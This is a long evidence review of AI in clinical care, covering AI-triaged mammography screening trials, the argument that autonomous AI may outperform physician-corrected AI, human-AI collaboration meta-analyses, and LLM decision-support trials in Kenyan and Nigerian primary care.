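Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI risk score could identify which scans need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

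At least one radiologist read every scan in the MASAI trial. The trial supports using AI to decide how much human attention a patient gets, but it did not test whether AI can clear a mammogram alone.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group in the MASAI trial needed 44% less reading and that its screening found 29% more cancers. Going from two readers per scan to one would halve the number of readings, so 44% is close to the most a programme can save while keeping a reader on every scan.

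*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a scan that seemed clear, either between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the best available guide to what the screening missed.

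| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it can't support AusDoc's headline that AI cut them. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. About a third of it comes from fewer cancers appearing later, and the rest from extra cancers found at screening. Early detection may have helped many of the women with these extra cancers, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them, and two years is too short to tell how many.

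MASAI is also imperfect evidence for strict role separation, because its radiologists did well while working with the AI's marks in front of them, an arrangement that Rajpurkar and Topol distrust. The trial fits Jia and colleagues' plan better, because that plan keeps a pathway in which clinicians and AI work together.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, went further by having software class low-risk mammograms as normal, while two radiologists read the others with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports the results for 31,301 women. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, more than is possible with MASAI's design. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls for further tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer detected.

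In Córdoba, two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way for comparison, so no woman had to depend on the software. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports 11 cancers that the AI strategy missed. In 91% of them, only one of the two radiologists had noticed the cancer. ScreenPoint makes the software and states in a disclaimer that neither the US clearance nor the European certificate covers AI-only reading.

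In September 2026 Vara obtained the first European certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that in the main study behind it, the German study PRAIM, radiologists read every scan and chose when to use the AI, so the study did not test reporting without a radiologist. Whether any screening programme adopts this use will depend on national guidelines. US federal mammography law does not allow it, according to slides from a 2025 National Academies workshop.

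PRAIM gives some idea of what an AI-only group would contain. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them. Radiologists using the AI recalled 1,905 women whose scans it had tagged normal, and 20 of these women had cancer. If the software had decided alone, 1,885 women would have avoided an unnecessary recall and 20 would have left with an undetected cancer. In the same group, 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after the AI warned a radiologist about a scan. The warnings led to about ten times as many cancer diagnoses as would have been missed by relying on the normal tags, but a programme can use the warnings and still have radiologists read every scan.

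### Confident and wrong

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. A model may give a high score to an image unlike anything in its training data. Researchers also haven't agreed on the best way to measure a model's uncertainty.

A deferral rule doesn't need the scores to be accurate probabilities, however. If 2% of diseased patients in the test scored below 0.3, a threshold of 0.3 has a 2% miss rate whether or not a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of disease. Overconfidence matters much less than whether the next patients resemble those in the test. The two main US radiology societies raised this second concern when they asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* quotes them on differences in equipment and imaging methods between sites.

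Rules based on clinical context handle some of the remaining cases. COBIx did not learn to recognise graft-versus-host disease, which is rare in the general population because it follows transplants, so its confidence about a slide showing the disease is uninformative. Sending every transplant patient's slides to a pathologist avoids this problem. But such rules cover only the dangers that someone has anticipated, and this one works only if the transplant is in the patient's record.

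### The cases left for clinicians

The cases that AI can clear are usually the quick ones. If a tool takes over 20% of a radiologist's X-rays, but those X-rays need only half the average reading time, it saves 10% of the radiologist's reading time. Jia and colleagues warn against reporting the share of cases removed as the share of work removed. The 44% reduction in MASAI is also in the number of readings, not the time spent on them.

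They also worry about training, because clinicians learn on simple cases first and need to see many normal ones to know what normal looks like. If they see mostly disease, they may start finding it where there is none. In the earlier example of 1,000 preventive X-rays, clearing the easy normal ones raises the share of abnormal X-rays in the radiologist's queue from 10% to 19%.

But a harder queue might improve attention, since hours of normal scans can make a reader careless. Rajpurkar's suggestion of doctor-first reading for trainees would keep some easy cases for teaching but reduce the saving. Nobody seems to have measured how these effects balance over several years.

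Dividing patients between AI and clinicians may be fairer to clinicians. When AI only assists, a doctor can become what Jia and colleagues call a "liability sink", who takes the blame for an output that nobody could have properly checked. A doctor who never sees the case is less likely to be blamed this way, but the risk may move to the company's own clinicians who audit the software's reports.

### Errors nobody sees

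Missed cases are as hard to notice in breast screening as in eye screening. The 45 cancers in PRAIM were found only because radiologists kept reading scans that the AI had tagged normal, and the count excludes any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

Vara addresses this by monitoring each site's cancer detection and recall rates, along with changes in equipment. If the figures move outside set limits, the site returns to full radiologist reading. This should catch a sudden failure, such as a new scanner that makes the model less accurate, but a slow increase in missed cancers would be much harder to detect. At the detection rate in PRAIM's AI group, 6.7 per 1,000, a site that screens 20,000 women a year would find 134 cancers. If the software clears 57% of the scans and its misses double from PRAIM's 1.7 per 10,000 cleared scans, the site would find about two fewer cancers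 that year, and chance alone can easily move the total by ten.

Interval cancers would eventually reveal the problem, but MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to measure their rate with moderate precision. Radiologists could also read a random sample of the cleared scans, but the sample would have to be even larger than in eye screening because the errors are rarer.

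## The case for AI that decides without a clinician's correction

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and three co-authors argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026) that on five cognitive tasks AI alone may soon give better care than physicians, including physicians who use AI. Their argument challenges every plan for dividing patients between AI and clinicians, because all of these plans give the difficult cases to clinicians on the assumption that clinicians will handle them better. They expect AI alone to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Radiology is an exception because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

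Two of the four have a financial interest in the answer. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) identifies Neal Khosla as chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic, and Vinod Khosla as an investor in Curai and OpenAI. Curai hasn't gone as far as the essay does. It treats patients with AI but keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Even if he is right, the financial interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence.

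### The five tasks

Emanuel and colleagues reviewed studies published since January 2024. The table gives a leading example for each task, with figures from Medical Economics and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

| Task | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Google's AMIE chatbot in 159 simulated consultations | 97% rated favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint | 50% |
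| Diagnosis | ChatGPT o3 on 377 complex cases | Right diagnosis ranked first in 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| Choosing tests | A Microsoft system on 56 hard cases, with an $8,000 budget | About four times as many right diagnoses, at $2,396 per case | $2,963 per case |
| Recommending treatment | A Cedars-Sinai system in 461 real visits | 77.1% optimal | 67.1% |
| Managing chronic disease | A voice assistant adjusting insulin in type 2 diabetes | Best dose after a median of 15 days | More than 56 days |

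Some of these comparisons were designed in ways that favour the AI. The physicians in the Microsoft study had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which they would normally have in practice. The insulin trial measured how fast patients reached the right dose, and software that patients can talk to at home may get them there faster without making better dosing decisions.

Most of the studies also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and Emanuel and colleagues think this strengthens their case. They discount a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. This is reasonable, since newer models are much more capable, but a study in which the physicians couldn't look anything up would still be flawed with a better model.

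### How corrections can lower accuracy

Better AI does not by itself make a physician's review harmful. The argument for that has three steps:

1. AI becomes more accurate than physicians at a task.
2. Physicians cannot reliably tell which of its answers are wrong.
3. Their corrections therefore remove more right answers than wrong ones.

Suppose AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A physician reviews all 100 answers and overrides 15 of them, of which 4 were wrong and 11 were right. Even if the physician replaces all 4 wrong answers with correct ones, the score falls:

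90 − 11 + 4 = 83

This physician isn't overriding at random. They reject 40% of the wrong answers and only 12% of the right ones, so they are about three times as likely to reject a wrong answer. But there are nine times as many right answers to spoil. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, review raises the score only when

(share of wrong answers corrected) / (share of right answers overridden) > a / (1 − a)

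The right-hand side is 9 when the AI is 90% accurate and 99 when it is 99% accurate. Emanuel makes the same point to Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, saying that as AI improves, a doctor's correction becomes more likely to add a mistake than to remove one.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran an experiment that allows the same calculation with real physicians. Forty-six of them answered multiple-choice dermatology questions, then saw the answer and sources that a language-model system called CORA had produced, and could change their minds. Over 736 decisions their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 644 times, or 87.5%. The physicians finished with a right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 cases where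 it was right:

644 − 67 + 31 = 608, or 82.6%

The physicians were about three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one, and they needed to be seven times as likely. This supports the argument, but in 61 of the 67 cases the physician had started with a wrong answer and stuck to it. People who have just committed to an answer may be harder to persuade than a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first, so the loss might be smaller in ordinary review.

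The experiment also suggests why physicians struggle to spot wrong answers. They kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong one, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with physicians judging the answer by its references, which can be convincing even when the answer is wrong.

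Other evidence is less favourable to removing the clinician's correction. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that when physicians disagreed with an AI agent and kept their own diagnosis, that diagnosis was right more often than wrong. The physicians varied considerably, so whether corrections help may depend partly on who makes them.

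Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a person made results worse when the AI alone outperformed the person alone. They give two reasons to expect this in medicine. People, especially highly trained experts, tend to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is called algorithm aversion. Clinicians can also lose skills through lack of practice, known as deskilling, which researchers have already seen in endoscopists who use AI during colonoscopies.

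This loss occurs only if physicians reject good advice, like the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment, who seldom switched to the right answer when their own was wrong. Automation bias, the danger that the medical bodies stress, would not cause it. A physician who approves everything wastes time but scores 90 in the example, the same as the AI.

### Where the argument stops

Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine with chess, where programs alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and programs by 2017. But a chess program has complete information about the board, so the argument holds in medicine only if the physician has no important information that the AI lacks. A physical examination often provides such information. A doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen and finds it rigid has a good reason to override a program that was given only the notes. Such corrections are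 much more likely to be right than those of a physician looking at the same text as the AI.

The case for AI that decides without a clinician's correction doesn't cover medical procedures. Medical Economics lists surgery, childbirth, colonoscopy and interventional radiology as work that current robots can't perform alone, so a surgeon will be in the room even if AI recommended the operation.

The arithmetic also holds only if each case has one right answer, regardless of what the patient wants. Suppose AI recommends the guideline chemotherapy for a man with advanced cancer, and his doctor overrides it because the man would rather spend his last months at home. A study that scores answers against the guideline would count the override as the doctor's error. An AI could ask the patient what he wants, but most of the studies in the table don't measure whether it does this well.

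Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, compares physicians to doormen. Automatic doors were supposed to replace doormen, who turned out to do much more than open doors. In a reply included in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler say that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths, whereas keeping a less accurate physician in charge might. Prasad adds that the person who comforts a patient could be a nurse rather than a specialist. These replies work well for comfort, which can be separated from the decision, but less well for the man with cancer, whose wishes are part of the decision.

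Higher accuracy doesn't settle who is accountable either, though the present arrangement is not obviously fair. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless treatment, but rejecting it means extra documentation and exposes the doctor if the tool is right. Toro-Tobon argues, as Jia and colleagues do with the term "liability sink", that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

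### Cases that someone has already summarised

A written test case contains the facts that matter, because an expert has usually chosen them. Real patients leave out important symptoms and mention irrelevant ones. Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when given curated facts, but points to a 2026 Oxford study in which laypeople using AI did much worse at diagnosis than the same AI given the written case.

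Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the people in that study were describing someone else's illness. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache", which a person in pain would be unlikely to do. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to AMIE, whose high scores for history-taking came from consultations with actors.

The better evidence for autonomous AI is a study of 461 real visits. The AI questioned patients through a structured online chat and then recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of the physicians who then saw the patients. The physicians had access to the AI's advice but may not have read it.

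KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI reasoning model the emergency records available at three points in a patient's stay. The model found the right diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, and its lead was widest when the least information was available, according to epocrates. The records were real and messy, but hospital staff had already decided what was worth recording. One of the researchers, Raj Manrai, told KIOS that nobody on the team thought the results supported replacing doctors.

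The most direct test is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). The AI, AMIE, took histories by text chat from 100 patients up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointment (90%) and ranked it first for 55 (56%). Reviewers who didn't know whether each plan came from AMIE or a clinician found no significant difference in diagnostic quality, appropriateness or safety, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

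This is an impressive result for a text chat with no physical examination. It shows that AMIE can gather usable facts from real patients, which answers much of the objection. But it doesn't show that AMIE outperforms the clinicians, which the argument against correction requires. The cases were also relatively easy, since each patient had a single non-emergency complaint and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgment of clinicians who could have read AMIE's list beforehand.

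### Severe errors that an average hides

In the override example, every error counts equally. The physician lowers the score from 90 to 83 by fixing 4 errors and adding 11. If the 4 were missed heart attacks and the 11 were unnecessary repeat blood tests, patients would be better off with the lower score. Here, review does more good than harm if the average error it removes is more than 2.75 times (11/4) as harmful as the average error it adds.

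AI can also make more mistakes with some patients than with others. The sepsis model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* gave good advice overall but worse advice in complex cases. The emergency study separately tested diagnoses that a doctor must not miss because the patient could die. The model did no better on these than attending physicians or residents, according to Seampoint's blog post *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine*.

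Small studies can't rule out such errors. The physicians who watched AMIE's chats never had to stop one for safety, but even if 100 consultations pass without a safety stop, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that physicians make severe errors too. They cite estimates of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and of inappropriate prescriptions for 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions. The sepsis researchers also note that physicians often do poorly in complex cases. AI should be compared with physicians, so it shouldn't be rejected just because it sometimes fails badly. But the comparison requires figures for severe errors by both, and Emanuel admitted to Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose.

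Fewer errors on a task may not mean healthier patients either. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. That trial tested AI as support for clinicians, so it provides little evidence about AI working alone, but almost none of the studies behind the five tasks measured patients' health.

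### Payment, regulation and training

Emanuel and colleagues don't claim that hospitals could switch to autonomous AI now. Insurers have no category for care delivered without a clinician, according to epocrates. Narrow services such as AI eye screening do have billing codes, so the gap mostly concerns whole consultations. Regulation and liability rules also assume human supervision. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on whether to assess generative AI devices in much the same way as physicians, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

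Medical schools still train students for tasks that AI will take over, according to the essay. Emanuel wants them to put more weight on empathy and connecting with patients. He also told Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during a power cut or cyberattack. This need is hard to reconcile with the essay's point about deskilling, because doctors who no longer make diagnoses will get worse at diagnosis. To maintain that skill, hospitals would have to pay for regular practice on cases that AI could handle better.

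Emanuel attributes the shortage of real-world studies to the lack of rules on payment, liability and regulation. But regulators and insurers will probably want such studies before they write the rules. Silent trials, like the one on chest X-rays in the NHS, can supply some of the evidence. They can't test how well AI takes a history, because patients have to talk to it. To test that, AMIE's researchers needed a physician to watch every chat.

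## Whether a clinician and an AI system do better together

Emanuel and colleagues think physicians' corrections may soon make AI's answers worse, while the American College of Physicians wants AI to support physicians instead of replacing them. The same experiment can seem to favour both positions, because a clinician may do better with AI than without it but still do worse than the AI alone.

Suppose a physician alone gets 70 of 100 diagnoses right, the AI alone gets 90, and the physician with the AI gets 80. If the law requires a physician to decide, the software is worth having because it adds ten correct diagnoses. If the AI were allowed to decide alone, keeping the physician in charge would result in ten fewer correct diagnoses.

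Charles Friedman's "fundamental theorem" of informatics, from 2009, is that a person working with an information resource does better than the same person without it. People who know the field well still confuse this comparison with one between the pair and the resource alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) describes AI systems that outperform people who have access to those same systems, and argues that such results contradict the theorem. They are not counterexamples, because the theorem only compares the person with and without the resource.

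### Experiments from many fields

Emanuel and colleagues rely on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It distinguishes "augmentation", where the human and AI together do better than the human alone, from "synergy", where they do better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

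They measure both in Hedges' *g*, which puts different kinds of scores on one scale:

g ≈ (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

If people working alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.64 means that the pair averages about 76.

| | Pair against the human alone | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.64 | −0.23 |
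| Where the AI was better alone | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| Where the human was better alone | Same comparison as on the right | +0.46 |

People using an AI that was better than they were improved a lot, but still fell well short of what the AI could have done alone. When the people were better than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone.

One set of experiments in the collection shows the contrast using different tasks but the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but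 they did not test it.

Their result mostly concerns systems in which a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which made up over 95% of those they studied. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The pooled result of those three leaned towards synergy, but they are far too few to judge proposals for dividing the work. The participants ranged from doctors to students and online crowdworkers, and the results varied widely. The benchmark is also demanding because researchers learn which party was better only after the experiment, whereas a hospital has to choose beforehand.

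Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. They found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies. From 420 papers, they estimate that a human and an AI together beat the human alone by 0.53 but trail whichever of the two is better alone by 0.35.

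The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 54 of the 451 experiments used for the comparison with humans alone also tested the AI alone. Leaving out the experiments with unusual results shrinks the loss to 0.20. The gain over humans may also be overestimated, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work. This is consistent with the case for splitting patients between them, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

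### Pooled studies of physicians

Physicians seem to gain less from AI assistance than people in general. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Access to an LLM improved diagnostic accuracy by a *g* of 0.20, with a plausible range of 0.12 to 0.29. This is a gain of three points if physicians' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The estimate is fairly precise, but it only compares physicians who had an LLM with physicians who did not.

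In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis in *npj Digital Medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at a broader range of clinical work and found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. These measured different things, so each pooled estimate rests on two or three of them. Accuracy in diagnosis and interpretation was 1.59 times as high with an LLM, but the uncertainty range ran from 0.08 to 32.74 times. The range is implausibly wide because the estimate rests on two studies, which provide too little data to estimate how much results vary.

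Scores that combined diagnosis and management rose by 4.9 points, with a range (0.7 to 9.1) that excluded zero. But Wang and colleagues also estimated that the result of a new study might fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The LLMs saved no time overall. They improved documentation, but factual errors remained common, at about 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the clinician and AI together did not always do better than the AI.

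These two meta-analyses support a modest gain over unaided physicians. For the comparison with AI alone, the individual trials are more informative.

### From GPT-4 as a tool to GPT-4 as a colleague

Much of this argument started with a trial that is now mainly of historical interest, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty physicians were given written cases, and half of them were randomly assigned to have GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

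So physicians had access to a program that was much better at the task, and it barely helped them. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. (How often physicians underuse good advice is a question about trust.)

A second trial used the same cases and scoring but changed how physicians worked with the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with clinicians and tested it with 70 of them. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The software then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. One group of 27 clinicians saw the AI's analysis first, while the other 43 wrote their own answers before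 getting the AI's as a second opinion.

Clinicians scored 85% with the AI as first opinion and 82% with it as second opinion, against 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%. The paper's abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the median, 89.5%, rounded up. Clinicians scored clearly higher with AI than without it, but the trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the answers that the second-opinion group wrote before seeing the AI's, so some of that group's gain may come from looking at the case again.

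Everett and colleagues also compared clinicians using the AI with the AI alone and found no statistically significant difference. But they scored only 30 of the AI's own answers, too few to reliably detect a gap of a few points. The trial therefore doesn't establish that clinicians using the AI did as well as the AI alone, and it provides no evidence that they did better.

The trial also provides little evidence about whether the clinician or the AI should go first. The 3-point difference between the groups may be chance, since the trial could only reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. However, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. One possible reason is that the AI's second opinion was not fully independent. The AI had instructions to disregard the clinician's answers, but they influenced it anyway. In a sample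 of 29 cases from each group, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, against 3% of first-opinion cases. A physician who takes this agreement as confirmation may only be seeing their own answers repeated.

The AI's analysis also made some clinicians' answers worse. In the second-opinion group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the clinician saw the analysis, though it rose in 52.

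Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since 2024 to the new way of working, because unaided clinicians and GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. This is good evidence that the poor result in 2024 didn't rule out a benefit for physicians. But 32% of physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

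*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) found a larger gap between physicians working with the AI and the AI alone. The study tested 81 orthopaedic physicians at three levels of experience, using the cases of 307 patients and the OrthoPilot system.

| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, mean score | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
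| *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, diagnostic accuracy | 52.5% to 60.9% | 65.0% to 68.0% | 76.4% |

The ranges in the last row span the averages for the three levels of experience. OrthoPilot helped every group, but even the best assisted group scored more than 8 points below OrthoPilot alone. Experts alone scored 60.9%, also below the system, so a loss would be expected from the 2024 meta-analysis.

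### When the AI has the last word

In all three studies, the clinician gave the final answer. Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues also had models give the final answer in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They used 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital and five models, of which OpenAI's o1 did best. Resident physicians listed possible diagnoses and improved their lists after seeing o1's. The researchers then gave physicians' lists to the models.

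The models ranked the right diagnosis first more often with the combined lists of several physicians than they did alone. A single physician's list sometimes helped a model and sometimes made it worse. This is some of the best evidence that people can add to what an AI achieves alone, provided their mistakes differ from the AI's. But the study is small, its physicians were still in training, and the arrangement that worked reliably needs several physicians to think about each patient, which few clinics could manage for ordinary cases.

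### The Kenyan trial

Real care is a harder test, and the largest trial so far took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. The trial randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o.

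The tool read the record as the officer filled it in, suggested diagnoses and treatments, and showed a green, yellow or red alert. Officers didn't have to ask it anything and could ignore it. Model fees were about four US cents per patient.

A panel of experienced clinicians, who did not know which officers had used the AI, reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and for the treatment plan the figure was 1.71. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts:

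| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly lower for the officers without AI. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, so the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics.

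The AI may have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one extra failure per 1,000. The trial therefore neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. It also had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can only show whether officers do better with AI than without it.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports an earlier review of the tool in Kenyan clinics, in which physicians checked 1,469 records from 2024. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first notes had been fully removed in the final record. But the tool gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. If the risks removed and the harms added are weighted equally, the tool did more good than harm, though a clinician who filtered its advice well would have kept most of the 67 out.

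### The Nigerian study

The Kenyan panel could judge only what officers had written down. In a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues added a physician who had examined the same patient (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026).

Each of 660 patients first saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and revised the plan. The patient then saw a physician, who made an independent assessment and provided treatment. The physician then rated the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. The LLM's feedback never affected anyone's care, so the study measures the quality of plans, not patients' health.

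The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients when using the LLM, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them give better care. But the physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans omitted a needed medicine slightly less often but included more tests of little use.

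Laboratory results are consistent with this. Abaluck and colleagues offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whatever the health worker had ordered. The LLM's feedback led workers to add 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive. The feedback did not significantly improve the match between treatment and disease for any of the three conditions.

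Yet academic physicians who read the notes for 59 of the patients clearly preferred the revised plans. By their ratings, the share of plans with an error fell by about 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site physicians' ratings showed a fall of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues picked these patients because the on-site ratings showed serious harm or a large change, so they aren't typical, but the two groups of reviewers still disagreed considerably.

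Much of the disagreement between the reviewers seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often recommended dealing with it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the physicians on site did. The academics may have known more about the long-term danger, while the physicians on site may have known that the patient came about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Most studies of AI in medicine rely on one kind of reviewer, so they would miss this disagreement.

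Keeping a person in charge didn't filter the advice very well either. Workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all its recommendations.

### Why better plans may not change 14-day outcomes

The Kenyan result may mean that the plans were better but the trial couldn't detect the benefit. Many patients in primary care have illnesses that pass by themselves. A child with a viral cold, for example, recovers whether or not the officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. Even meaningful improvements in reasoning may then make little measurable difference, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

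Suppose the AI corrects the plans of 100 patients in every 1,000, and a wrong plan would have led to treatment failure in one of every 20 of them. That prevents

100 × 1/20 = 5 failures per 1,000 patients

This happens to equal the trial's best estimate of the effect. It would be a worthwhile gain for four cents a patient, but a trial of this size can't reliably detect it. With a 2% failure rate, each group would have about 93 failures, and chance alone could make the groups differ by 26. The AI would have had to prevent more than a quarter of all failures for its effect to be distinguishable from chance. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. The researchers similarly think a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on hospital stays and deaths.

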